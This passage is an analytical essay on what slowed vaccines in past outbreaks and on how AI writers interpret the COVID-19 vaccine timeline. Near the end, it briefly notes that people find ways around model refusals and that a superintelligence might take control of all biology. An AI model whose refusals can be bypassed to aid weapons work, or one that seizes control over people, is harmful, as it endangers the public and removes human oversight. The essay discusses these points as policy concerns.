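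Drug designers have found a way around the problem. In June 2025 the FDA approved lenacapavir to prevent HIV. The drug is injected twice a year and prevented nearly all infections in its trials. Price and delivery now limit how many people it protects.

### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The United States declared an emergency over a new H1N1 flu on 26 April 2009. Manufacturers only had to change the strain in their usual flu vaccines, and the FDA approved several pandemic vaccines on 15 September. That was 142 days after the declaration, less than half the time Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took in 2020.

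But there was very little vaccine. Federal officials had told states to expect 120 to 160 million doses in October, but fewer than 17 million shipped that month, according to a 2011 GAO review. Cases peaked in the last week of October, and people who wanted the vaccine could not easily get it until late December. When the flu season began, about half of adults were willing to take the vaccine, but only 23% got it.

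The manufacturers grew the virus in chicken eggs, and this virus grew poorly. One company's president told Congress that the government's samples yielded a third to a half of what the company had expected (The Washington Times (2009)). Thomas Frieden, who ran the CDC, told a House subcommittee that officials "should have been more skeptical" of their supply forecasts (The Washington Times (2009)). The forecasts improved in November, after the health department posted its own staff at the plants.

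Borse, Shrestha and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010*, estimated the harm caused by the delay. To calculate how many cases each week's doses prevented, they multiplied the number of people vaccinated by the chance that a person had not yet had the flu, the chance of catching it later, and the vaccine's effectiveness. By their estimate, the program prevented only about 1 million of 62 million cases, and about 300 deaths. They then changed one input at a time.

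| Version of the program | Cases prevented |
| --- | --- |
| As it happened, starting 3 October | 1.0 million |
| Vaccine 85% effective instead of 62% (less in people over 65) | 1.4 million |
| Started two weeks earlier | 1.6 million |
| Started eight weeks earlier, on 8 August | 4.2 million |

Getting the same vaccine two weeks sooner would have helped more than a much better vaccine. The last row is a rough test of the 100 Days Mission, because 8 August was 104 days after the emergency began. Even then, the program would have prevented only about 7% of cases, though the model leaves out the infections that vaccinated people would not have passed on. *A Perspective on Multiple Waves of Influenza Pandemics*, which does simulate transmission, finds that vaccinating two months earlier would have cut infections significantly, while a larger supply in October would have made little difference.

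Norway did better with a vaccine that contained an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response so each dose needs less antigen. The United States had bought adjuvant too but kept it in reserve. About 40% of Norwegians eventually took the vaccine, but *Effect of Vaccines and Antivirals during the Major 2009 A(H1N1) Pandemic Wave* (de Blasio, Iversen and Scalia Tomba, 2012) concludes that it came too late to have a strong effect. The paper estimates that vaccines and antiviral drugs together prevented 11 to 12% of cases, with vaccination accounting for about three-quarters of that reduction.

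POGO, a watchdog group, argued at the time that a faster vaccine made without eggs could have been ready if the government had asked for bids before October 2007. The government awarded the contract only in June 2009. POGO was probably too optimistic, since the FDA did not license a seasonal vaccine from the company that won it until 2013, but the general complaint is fair because people had known for decades that making vaccines in eggs was slow. Better science could have helped a little by predicting how well the new virus would grow, but it was more important for somebody to pay for a different kind of factory before the pandemic.

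### Ebola

An Ebola vaccine was held up for lack of a few million dollars. According to Pinchin (2019), *Behind the Life-saving Ebola Vaccine is a Story of Missed Opportunity*, Canadian government scientists had a vaccine that worked in monkeys as early as 2003. In 2005 they asked for $6 million for human trials but got $2 million, which paid only for more work on monkeys. No large company was interested, and in 2010 a small Iowa firm, NewLink Genetics, licensed the vaccine for $205,000. "Nobody developed this vaccine for outbreaks in Africa," the epidemiologist David Heymann told Pinchin. The work that was done had depended on American fears of bioterrorism after 2001.

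No human trial of the vaccine had begun when Ebola reached West Africa, where the virus infected about 28,600 people and killed 11,300. Development then moved quickly. Trials in people started in October 2014, the drug company Merck took over the vaccine in November, and an efficacy trial began in Guinea the following spring.

By then Guinea had fewer than 30 confirmed cases a week among 12 million people, so an ordinary trial might never have finished. The researchers instead recruited people who were likely to be infected. Whenever a new case appeared, they listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, and randomly assigned the whole group, called a ring, to vaccination either immediately or three weeks later. *The ring vaccination trial* says the researchers used no placebo because people in Guinea and abroad found it unacceptable to leave contacts unprotected when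 a promising vaccine was available.

*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports that, from ten days after assignment, none of the people vaccinated immediately fell ill, compared with 16 people in the rings assigned to delayed vaccination. About 0.5% of those eligible in the delayed rings caught Ebola within a few weeks, roughly the monthly rate of infection in Moderna's placebo group when COVID-19 was spreading widely. The first results came out in July 2015, about four months after the trial began. *Development of Pandemic Vaccines* reports that two other trials started too late in the epidemic to measure efficacy. The ring design was a clever idea that saved a great deal of time, but it also needed people who could trace contacts.

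If Canada had found the other $4 million in 2005, doctors could probably have started using the vaccine when the WHO declared an emergency in August 2014, when fewer than 2,000 cases had been reported. The vaccine would not have prevented all later cases, because someone would also have had to stockpile it, and contact tracing was failing that summer. In a later outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, health workers had vaccinated 178,000 people by August 2019, but more than 1,800 people still died. Pinchin reports that 30 to 40% of new cases there had no known link to earlier ones.

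The same thing has now happened with Bundibugyo, the Ebola virus behind the 2026 outbreak. Thomas Geisbert, a virologist at the University of Texas Medical Branch, tested a vaccine against it in 2011, and all three vaccinated monkeys stayed well. Nobody paid to test it in people (*The Most Promising Ebola Vaccine Has Been Sitting on the Shelf*, WIRED, June 2026). CEPI's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness* blames the market rather than a lack of scientific knowledge. That is mostly right, but people also misjudged the risk. Geisbert had thought Bundibugyo was the least likely Ebola virus to return. "We guessed wrong," he told WIRED. The virus had caused only two small outbreaks before, so a better forecaster might have guessed wrong too, which is a reason to prepare for all the Ebola viruses.

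The first efficacy trial began on 26 October (Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026)), 164 days after Congo declared the outbreak. It started with Merck's vaccine, whose protection against Bundibugyo is uncertain. Oxford's vaccine, designed for Bundibugyo, joined on 30 November. By 29 November, Congo had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). Geisbert's vaccine, which the WHO had considered the most promising in June, was not yet in the trial. At the start of the outbreak it existed only as a design with good animal results, and Oxford's practiced way of making vaccines turned out to matter more. The Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine (CEPI's *First vaccine designed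 for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026)), so evidence that it works may now be in shorter supply than doses.

### Mpox

When mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread around the world in May 2022, a licensed vaccine already existed. The Danish company Bavarian Nordic made the vaccine, Jynneos, which the FDA describes as originally developed for use after a smallpox attack. The United States had received nearly 30 million doses in earlier years and let them expire, Health Policy Watch reported. About 15 million more existed only in bulk, not yet in vials, and a handful of rich countries had claimed almost all of them.

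The American government owned more than 1.1 million finished doses of monkeypox vaccine that were stuck in Denmark because the FDA had not yet inspected the plant that filled them (Perrone (2022), for the Associated Press). The agency finished the inspection in mid-July. Its approval on 27 July released 786,000 doses, according to Healio's *FDA OKs Bavarian Nordic’s manufacturing facility, increasing monkeypox vaccine supply* (2022). That was 70 days after the first American case and shortly before the outbreak peaked. Scheduling the inspection earlier could have prevented this delay.

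Once officials were worried, they found ways to speed up the vaccine supply. Bavarian Nordic hired a contractor in Michigan to fill vials and planned to set up the work in three months instead of the usual nine (CHEManager (2022)). On 9 August the FDA let clinics inject a fifth of the normal dose into the skin. The FDA relied mainly on antibody measurements from one earlier trial of about 500 people, which was similar to the evidence it had rejected for half doses of Moderna's vaccine in January 2021.

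The delay probably caused few deaths in the United States, because the mpox outbreak killed only a few dozen people there and many of the men at risk changed their behavior. Congo, where mpox had been killing people for decades, received its first vaccine doses in September 2024.

### Easy and hard targets

Organizational problems held back the response to flu, Ebola and mpox, where the biology was manageable. HIV's biology is harder, and a lack of knowledge held back development of a vaccine. This distinction is partly true by definition, since once a design works, any further delay must have some other cause. The important question for the future is how often pathogens with difficult biology will appear.

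As a rough guide, a vaccine is probably feasible if most people recover from the infection and are then immune for a while. Most viruses that spread quickly through the air fit this pattern, so the next natural pandemic will probably have more in common with COVID-19 than with HIV. But HIV has killed more than 40 million people, more than COVID-19 on most estimates. Tuberculosis still kills over a million people a year, and its only licensed vaccine is a century old and protects adults poorly.

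COVID-19 is therefore weak evidence about the value of intelligence against a hard target. An AI that worked out an HIV vaccine would do far more good than one that designed Moderna's vaccine in two minutes, and probably more than any reform of the FDA.

### Deliberately made pathogens

As far as anyone knows, nobody has caused a pandemic with an engineered pathogen, so any claim about such a pandemic is an extrapolation. Some people fear such a pathogen enough to want superintelligence as protection. How hard the pathogen would be to target would depend largely on how new it was.

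If an attacker used a known disease, the existing research and vaccines would still apply, and the response would depend on stockpiles, factories and clinics, as it did with mpox. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* says the most immediate danger is that AI lowers the expertise needed for this kind of misuse. It treats AI-assisted design of pathogens as a graver but mainly longer-term threat. In March 2025 the National Academies concluded that AI tools could not yet design a pandemic virus from scratch, but AI has improved a great deal since then.

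An unfamiliar pathogen would make knowledge scarcer, and natural diseases provide evidence of this. Merck's Ebola vaccine targets a surface protein that differs by about 35% in Bundibugyo virus (National Geographic's *Why existing vaccines won’t help this Ebola outbreak*), and it only partially protected monkeys against Bundibugyo. The licensed Ebola drugs did not cover Bundibugyo either (the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*). By early 2023, new variants of the COVID-19 virus had escaped every antibody drug the FDA had authorized against it. It is conjecture that someone could engineer such resistance and still have a pathogen that spreads well. If they could, researchers would have to do in weeks the kind of work that took Graham and McLellan a decade, and more capable AI would matter much more than it did in 2020.

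Nabi (2026), in *Biodefense Blind Spot*, argues that American surveillance, which looks for variants of known pathogens, could not detect an artificial one unlike anything in nature. This seems too strong. Doctors notice sick patients whatever the cause, and sequencing soon identified the new virus in Wuhan, though its resemblance to SARS helped. The Belfer Center recommends wider use of sequencing that reads all the genetic material in a sample, which doesn't require knowing what to look for. Nabi is more convincing in saying that responding to a deliberate attack also requires working out who did it, which pandemic agencies are not set up to do.

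Delay would do more harm if the pathogen spread faster, though it is a guess that an engineered one would spread faster than a natural one. In mid-March 2020, infections in Britain doubled about every four days. At that rate, 100 infections would double 25 times in 100 days, to more than three billion. In practice people would change their behavior long before then, but a vaccine on day 100 would be of limited use unless something else had slowed the spread. If a pathogen were released in several places, there would also be no early warning like the one other countries got from Wuhan, and no chance of containing the outbreak at its source. Much of what helps in the first 100 days, such as respirators, clean air and tests, depends more on stockpiles and factories than on new ideas.

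Regulators might also loosen the rules for a deadlier disease. Suppose a vaccine prevents only 30% of deaths and itself kills one recipient in 1,000. Against a disease that kills half the people it infects, anyone with more than about a 0.7% chance of infection would be better off vaccinated. Against COVID-19, which killed about one in 10,000 infected 25-year-olds, the same vaccine would have killed more 25-year-olds than it saved. Regulators and the public seem to reason a little like this. During Ebola outbreaks, Guinea's vaccine trial had no placebo group, and Congo gave an unlicensed vaccine to 178,000 people.

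A deadly disease doesn't always get a fast response. Bundibugyo ebolavirus has killed about half of its confirmed patients, yet Oxford's vaccine took 199 days to enter an efficacy trial. Fear doesn't always make people cooperate, either. In September 2014, villagers in Guinea killed eight members of a team that had come to teach them about Ebola. After a deliberate attack, governments might also treat samples and genetic sequences as evidence and share them less, though this is conjecture.

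If regulators accepted antibody results in place of an efficacy trial, manufacturing would probably become the limiting factor, as it would have in 2020. For a virus as hard to vaccinate against as HIV, looser rules would only let people take an ineffective vaccine sooner.

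## How writers on AI interpret the episode

People who write about AI mostly bring up the COVID-19 vaccines to make a point about something else, such as how soon AI could cure cancer or whether governments would take its advice. They agree on most of the dates but disagree about which delays more intelligence could have removed, and they often have different kinds of AI in mind.

### How quickly regulators could have approved the vaccine

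Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and can direct laboratory work through a computer. He doubts that even this AI would transform the world in days, but he also doubts that missing data and social obstacles would leave it with little to contribute. He asks what else a task needs besides intelligence, since an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five limits, which the table illustrates with examples from the vaccine effort that are not his.

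| Limit on what intelligence can do | Example from 2020 | Possible way around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the outside world | Volunteers waited 28 days between doses | A vaccine that needs only one dose |
| Need for data | Nobody knew what antibody level protected people | Earlier research on related viruses |
| Intrinsic complexity | Merck's candidates disappointed in people | Testing many candidates at once |
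| Constraints from humans | The FDA wanted two months of safety data | Emergency rules agreed in advance |
| Physical laws | None that mattered much | None needed |

Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken over time. At first an AI would still have to wait for clinical trials. Over the following years it could invent laboratory methods that replace animal tests, improve the trial system, or help create jurisdictions with less bureaucracy. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease. He is very skeptical that it could compress a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to be done in sequence.

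Moderna's vaccine is a fair example of scientists getting around an obstacle this way. Preparing a protein vaccine for human trials usually takes more than a year, and they cut that to weeks by inventing a different kind of vaccine. The vaccine is a less clear example of intelligence being scarce. Amodei thinks a few talented people make most of the important discoveries and could often have made them years earlier. But he also says a lack of support from other scientists often delays such work, and gives mRNA vaccines as a case. A brilliant AI would also need somebody to fund its experiments. In 2016, the reviewer read a good proposal and still doubted that a vaccine against all coronaviruses would matter much.

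His most specific claim about COVID-19 is that the mRNA vaccines, which took nine months to be approved, arguably should have taken about two. He blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a large study, whereas the mRNA vaccines worked very well. Nine months is the time from Moderna's first injection to the vaccine's authorization. Two months after that injection, in mid-May 2020, the last of the first 45 volunteers had just had their second dose, and Moderna had not decided how much vaccine to give. The FDA would have had to approve the vaccine based on antibody results from a few dozen people. In June, Moderna had enough vaccine for about 15,000 people, so approval in May would have protected hardly anyone unless it had also led somebody to pay for more factories.

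The claim is easier to defend if the two months start with the phase 3 trial on 27 July, which would put approval in late September. That date is only slightly too early for showing efficacy, since with much faster recruitment Moderna could have had its first 53 cases by early or mid-October. But approval in late September would have left the FDA with only about a month of safety data after the second dose. Amodei is right that a strong effect shows up early, and Pfizer's vaccine would almost certainly have passed a test after only 32 cases. However, a highly effective vaccine still needs the same gap between doses, and its rare side effects take just as long to detect.

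By February 2026 Dario Amodei was using the vaccine as an example of a delay that AI would also face. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that the vaccine reached everyone, but "it took a year and a half." He was explaining why Anthropic buys less computing power than its growth might seem to justify. If AI invented a cure for every disease, companies would still have to make the cures, win approval and deliver them, and an AI company that expected the revenue a year too early could go bankrupt. A year and a half is about right for Americans who wanted the vaccine, but too short for most of the world. In June 2022 only 13% of people in low-income countries had completed a first course.

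The example fits poorly with his 2024 essay, in which he wrote that medicines generally reach people once someone develops them. He told Patel he still expects this in rich countries, because regulators find it hard to stop a product that makes a lot of money, and that he worries more about poor ones. COVID-19 vaccines give little support to his argument about rich countries. Manufacturers earned only a small fraction of what the vaccines were worth to society, so they had far less reason to hurry than the public did, and governments had to supply much of the money. He also expects AI to discover drugs faster than regulators can process them, and wants simpler approval for drugs whose benefits are obvious.

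Ruxandra Teslo, who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, doubts that better drugs would speed up trials as much as he thinks. Her *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) replies to another remark he made to Patel, that trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. She thinks this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, and AI might raise that share. But clinics would still have to recruit patients and follow them long enough to see a difference, however good the drug was.

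Her best example is osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as older women do, and drug results in these rats predict results in people so well that about 84% of phase 3 trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The tuberculosis vaccine trial that Więcek priced at $550 million falls in the same range.

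Moderna's vaccine mostly supports Teslo's argument. Its designers got it right the first time, but the trials still took 245 days to produce an efficacy result. However, she gives too little weight to the time that confidence in a drug could save overall, even if no single trial got shorter. Companies usually run the phases one after another so that they can stop paying when a drug fails. If nine drugs in ten worked, a company would risk much less by starting the late trial and the factory early, as the vaccine makers did in 2020 with a lot of government money.

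She also argues that AI will not become accurate enough to make trials a formality until it has learned from many more small trials in people, because animals and cell cultures are imperfect guides. She would let American researchers start most early trials as Australians do, by getting an ethics committee's approval and notifying the regulator, which can still stop the trial. People in the industry told her that this process starts trials about twice as fast as the American one. The change would have saved Moderna at most a week, because the FDA took only seven days to decide on the company's first trial. It would probably do more good between pandemics, by making it cheaper to test vaccines for viruses that few people worry about.

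Her other main proposal is for regulators to accept more surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict whether patients will benefit. A correlate of protection is one example. The FDA usually accepts such measurements for blood cancers and accepts them about half the time for solid tumors. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumors. Researchers spent 12 years getting bone density qualified as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials, and she blames scattered data, weak incentives and a slow process more than the science. For COVID-19, however, the science was missing in 2020. Once the efficacy trials supplied it, the FDA quickly began judging some vaccines mainly on antibodies.

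### Whether leaders would have listened to better advice

Carl Shulman thinks most of the failures of 2020 happened because people lacked knowledge or couldn't recognize who had it. In 2024 he argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that trustworthy AI advisers could have prevented them.

Besides forecasting the epidemic, the AI advisers he has in mind would show leaders how each policy affected what the leaders themselves wanted, including reelection. They would also protect officials from blame, because it is hard to attack an official for following advice that everyone knows to be honest. Officials who ignored the advice would look worse if things went wrong. The advisers would also make up for a shortage of trusted experts. For example, a president who wanted a vaccine quickly could have an AI monitor every office where the work might stall and suggest which rule or person to change.

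Shulman described what AI advisers would have done at each stage of the pandemic. Before it began, they would have shown that avoiding a loss of over $10 trillion justified spending as much as $100 billion a year on prevention. In China, they would have warned national leaders how badly an outbreak could damage the Communist Party and given local officials a safe reason to report it. In Washington, they would have advised the president to get a working test out over the CDC's objections, spend at least ten times as much on vaccines, and run challenge trials. Later, an AI that conservatives trusted would have told them that refusing vaccines was killing conservative voters.

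He is most convincing on spending. An official who paid for a vaccine that failed risked embarrassment, but hardly anyone would have blamed the same official for a factory that was never built. In 2020 economists gave well-known public advice that might have corrected this imbalance, but governments bought only about half the capacity they recommended. An AI would have had to be much more persuasive than the economists.

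Some of Shulman's other examples fit the facts less well. The order not to publish the genome came from China's National Health Commission, so local officials were not simply hiding bad news from the capital. Other laboratories were waiting for the FDA, not the CDC, so a president who overruled the CDC would have overruled the wrong agency. But the FDA did not know how badly the CDC's kit was performing, which supports his general point. Shulman also thinks challenge trials would have brought the vaccine forward by months, but preparing one took about eight months, and the gain would probably have been a month at most.

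Advice that serves a leader's own goals can also do harm. In the autumn of 2020 President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, and the White House tried to block the FDA's request for two months of safety data. An adviser working for his reelection might have found a way to block it. Willingness to be vaccinated had already fallen sharply, and a visible political victory over the FDA could have pushed it lower. Shulman's scheme works when a leader's interests match the public's, which they often but not always did in 2020.

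One of Wiblin's objections was that some questions can't be answered until somebody does the experiment. Shulman replied that some people forecast much better than others, so forecasting must involve skill. He said the people who understood vaccines best were more likely to expect a fast one, while others assumed that trials would be slow because they had been slow before. This is a good answer about timetables but a weaker one about whether a particular vaccine will work, since Merck's scientists knew as much about vaccines as almost anyone and both of their candidates failed.

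Even on timetables, a better forecast helps only if somebody uses it. Skilled human forecasters already existed in January 2020, and there is little sign that governments relied on them. AI would help mainly by supplying enough forecasters for every county health department to have its own, but none of them could have read the sequences that Chinese laboratories were keeping secret.

Wiblin also doubted that people would trust the advice, even from an AI with an excellent record. Shulman answered that leaders would not need to convince everyone, because they could consult an AI that their own allies had built or checked and change their own decisions. He thought that even 5% of voters could have an enormous effect if they used honest AI to judge which party would leave them better off. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are less hopeful about leaders.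 They point out that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. An AI built by a leader's allies could easily have the same faults as those advisers. Shulman himself told 80,000 Hours that some people will want an AI that protects their beliefs. He said AI will make public reasoning either much better or much worse, and his best guess is better.

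Wiblin's last objection was that politics is about power. In 2020, for example, the Democrats could have asked their own advisers how to slow the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that most people would find this horrible, and that such tactics work only when voters blame the wrong party, which honest AI would make less likely. Export bans are a harder case for him, because Indian voters could easily see who benefited when their government kept vaccine at home in 2021, and better-informed voters would probably have demanded the same thing.

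Advice would not have removed the need for people to carry out decisions. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), deny that general AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". The government knew in June 2020 that the Emergent plant in Baltimore was short of trained staff, and the plant was still hiring in spring 2021.

### How fast institutions can change

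Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities grow quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and changing how people work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, because factory owners first had to rearrange their factories around production lines.

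Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, much as some AI models for reading COVID-19 scans relied on whether the patient was lying down. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI can gain some of the most valuable knowledge only through experiments on people, and that society probably won't let developers expand such experiments rapidly, and shouldn't.

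The vaccine campaign does not fit this view well. No mRNA vaccine had reached the market in March 2020, and 16 months later about two-thirds of American adults had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Pfizer and Moderna enrolled more than 70,000 people in their trials within a few months. Just over three months after it was first planned, the RECOVERY trial produced a result that changed treatment across Britain. Institutions can evidently move fast when people are frightened and governments carry the financial risk, so the history of electric motors may be a poor guide to an emergency. But the fast work followed years of slower work. Karikó and Weissman had published their key result in 2005, and Moderna had practiced its manufacturing method for a decade.

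MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about what happens when science speeds up but decision-making doesn't. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they ask readers to imagine the past century's inventions arriving at their real pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have had far less time to understand each invention before deciding how to respond. Their COVID-19 example is the FDA's meeting on Pfizer's vaccine, held about a month after the first results.

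Regulatory approval added little delay in 2020 but would matter more if the science got faster. Moderna's application and the FDA's review took 32 of the 342 days. If everything before them had gone ten times faster, the total would have been 63 days, and these two steps would have taken about half of it. Biology rules out a speedup that large for a vaccine trial, but approval would still take up a larger share of the total wherever AI shortened the research and the approval rules stayed the same.

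Some writers on AI recommend starting on slow reforms now instead of leaving them to a future superintelligence. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and AI might not speed up the negotiations much. These writers also want civil servants to be able to use the best AI models, which rules on procurement and data privacy often prevent. The pandemic is good evidence for starting reforms early. South Korea had working tests early because its legislature had changed the law after the 2015 MERS outbreak. Proposing that change in February 2020 would have been too late, as would proposing the Pandemic Agreement, which countries have still not finished.

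Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply a similar argument to medicine. Some people predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and others answer that clinical trials will slow it down. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but complain that the discussion usually stops there, without asking what prevents more drug testing on computers or how regulators could work differently. Their views on reform are close to Teslo's and even to Amodei's, though Amodei expects institutions to change much faster. They were announcing a new research organization to study such bottlenecks, so they have an interest in saying that others neglect the subject.

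Kapoor and Narayanan also want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In another 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare this with trying to keep dangerous AI away from people who would misuse it. Inspectors can control the spread of nuclear weapons because these depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best, so restrictions could delay access by a few months at most. Kapoor and Narayanan would defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps in these defenses.

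These measures are sensible, but most of them make an attack harder and would do little to help people once a disease was spreading. Judging from COVID-19, it would also help to have factories that stay in use, a standing trial network like RECOVERY, and stocks of respirators and tests. Kapoor and Narayanan also draw much of their optimism from computer security, where defenders have repeatedly caught up with new kinds of attack. But a software company can send out a fix for a flaw in days, while even the most ambitious plan for a vaccine takes 100 days.

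Their explanation of why governments neglect resilience is more persuasive. Resilience needs legislatures to provide money and many agencies to work together, while a president can restrict AI companies with an order. The expired mpox vaccine and the canceled mRNA projects in the United States are examples of this neglect.

### Whether superintelligence would protect people from an engineered plague

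Some people want to build superintelligence quickly because they think an engineered plague could otherwise wipe out humanity. They expect superintelligence to shut down dangerous research, or to develop countermeasures good enough to stop any infection. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt this. Developers can train their models to refuse to help with weapons, but people find ways around refusals, and at least one company will probably do the training badly. A larger problem would remain even if refusals were perfect, because as AI advances biology in general, experts will eventually know enough to make pathogens that nobody can make today, without asking an AI for help. If AI fits a century of progress into ten years, governments will have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred.

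The essay also argues that a superintelligence could remove the danger only by controlling all advanced biology, which would leave people with little say over their own future. The dangerous period would be shortest if AI went quickly from speeding up research to controlling everything, but people would then have the least time to make sure the AI was safe.

This does not quite settle the matter, because AI could raise the risk at first and still lower the total. To use invented numbers, suppose that without superintelligence the chance of such a plague is 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. If AI made a plague five times as likely for ten years and then ended the risk, the total would be about 5%. But the usual alternative to building superintelligence now is building it later. Waiting ten years would add only ten more years at 0.1%, or one percentage point, so hurrying would be worthwhile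 only if it raised the chance of an AI catastrophe by less than that. Someone who thought a plague far more likely would get a different answer, but the example shows why the danger from AI itself matters so much to the argument.

One reader of *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* objected that it assumed AI would speed up biology but not the work of keeping it safe. This reader argued that in computer security, releasing a powerful model in stages gives defenders time to fix the flaws it can find. Another reply was that states with a modest budget may for decades have been able to make a world-ending pathogen but not wanted to, so what matters is how much AI helps terrorist groups that do want to. A further complaint was that the same reasoning would have condemned the internet, which made dangerous information and like-minded people much easier to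 find. The comparison is a fair test of consistency, but it does not show that either risk is small.

Only the reader who proposed steering AI toward defense offered much of an alternative. Developers could gather data and train models for monitoring biological hazards, and governments could use AI to spot threats earlier. The reader expected this to provide a lot of time but not permanent safety. More surveillance is dangerous, so the reader suggested systems that outsiders could verify were monitoring only biology.

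COVID-19 is evidence about only the defensive half of this dispute. A superintelligence that designed a perfect vaccine in a second would have saved Moderna two days. To protect people within weeks, it would also have needed regulators who accepted its predictions in place of trials, and factories ready to make the doses. An attacker needs neither, and Kapoor and Narayanan note that misuse does not have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology. Attackers still need materials, equipment and skills that people learn only by doing. But most of what slowed the vaccine in 2020 would slow a defense against an engineered plague but not the plague itself.

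The case for superintelligence is stronger if the pathogen is as hard to vaccinate against as HIV. Narrow tools might then fail to find a vaccine in time, and a far more capable AI might be the only way to get one. People would still need respirators, clean air and tests to survive until the vaccine arrived.

Narrow tools combined with reform have the better record so far. The Greek border system found nearly twice as many infected travelers as random testing would have, because the government had agreed to act on its results. The weakness of this option is political. One reader of the essay wanted large-scale air filtering and sewage monitoring, and thought COVID-19 should have persuaded everyone to pay for them. Instead, the reader wrote, American voters dismissed the pandemic as "overblown" and pushed Trump into disowning the vaccine program he had started. The essay recommends proceeding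 carefully and dealing with dangerous advances as researchers identify them, without endorsing a rush to superintelligence or any particular set of tools. That approach also needs governments willing to act before anything has gone wrong. A superintelligence might not need their cooperation, but it would then have the kind of control over people that the essay warns about.
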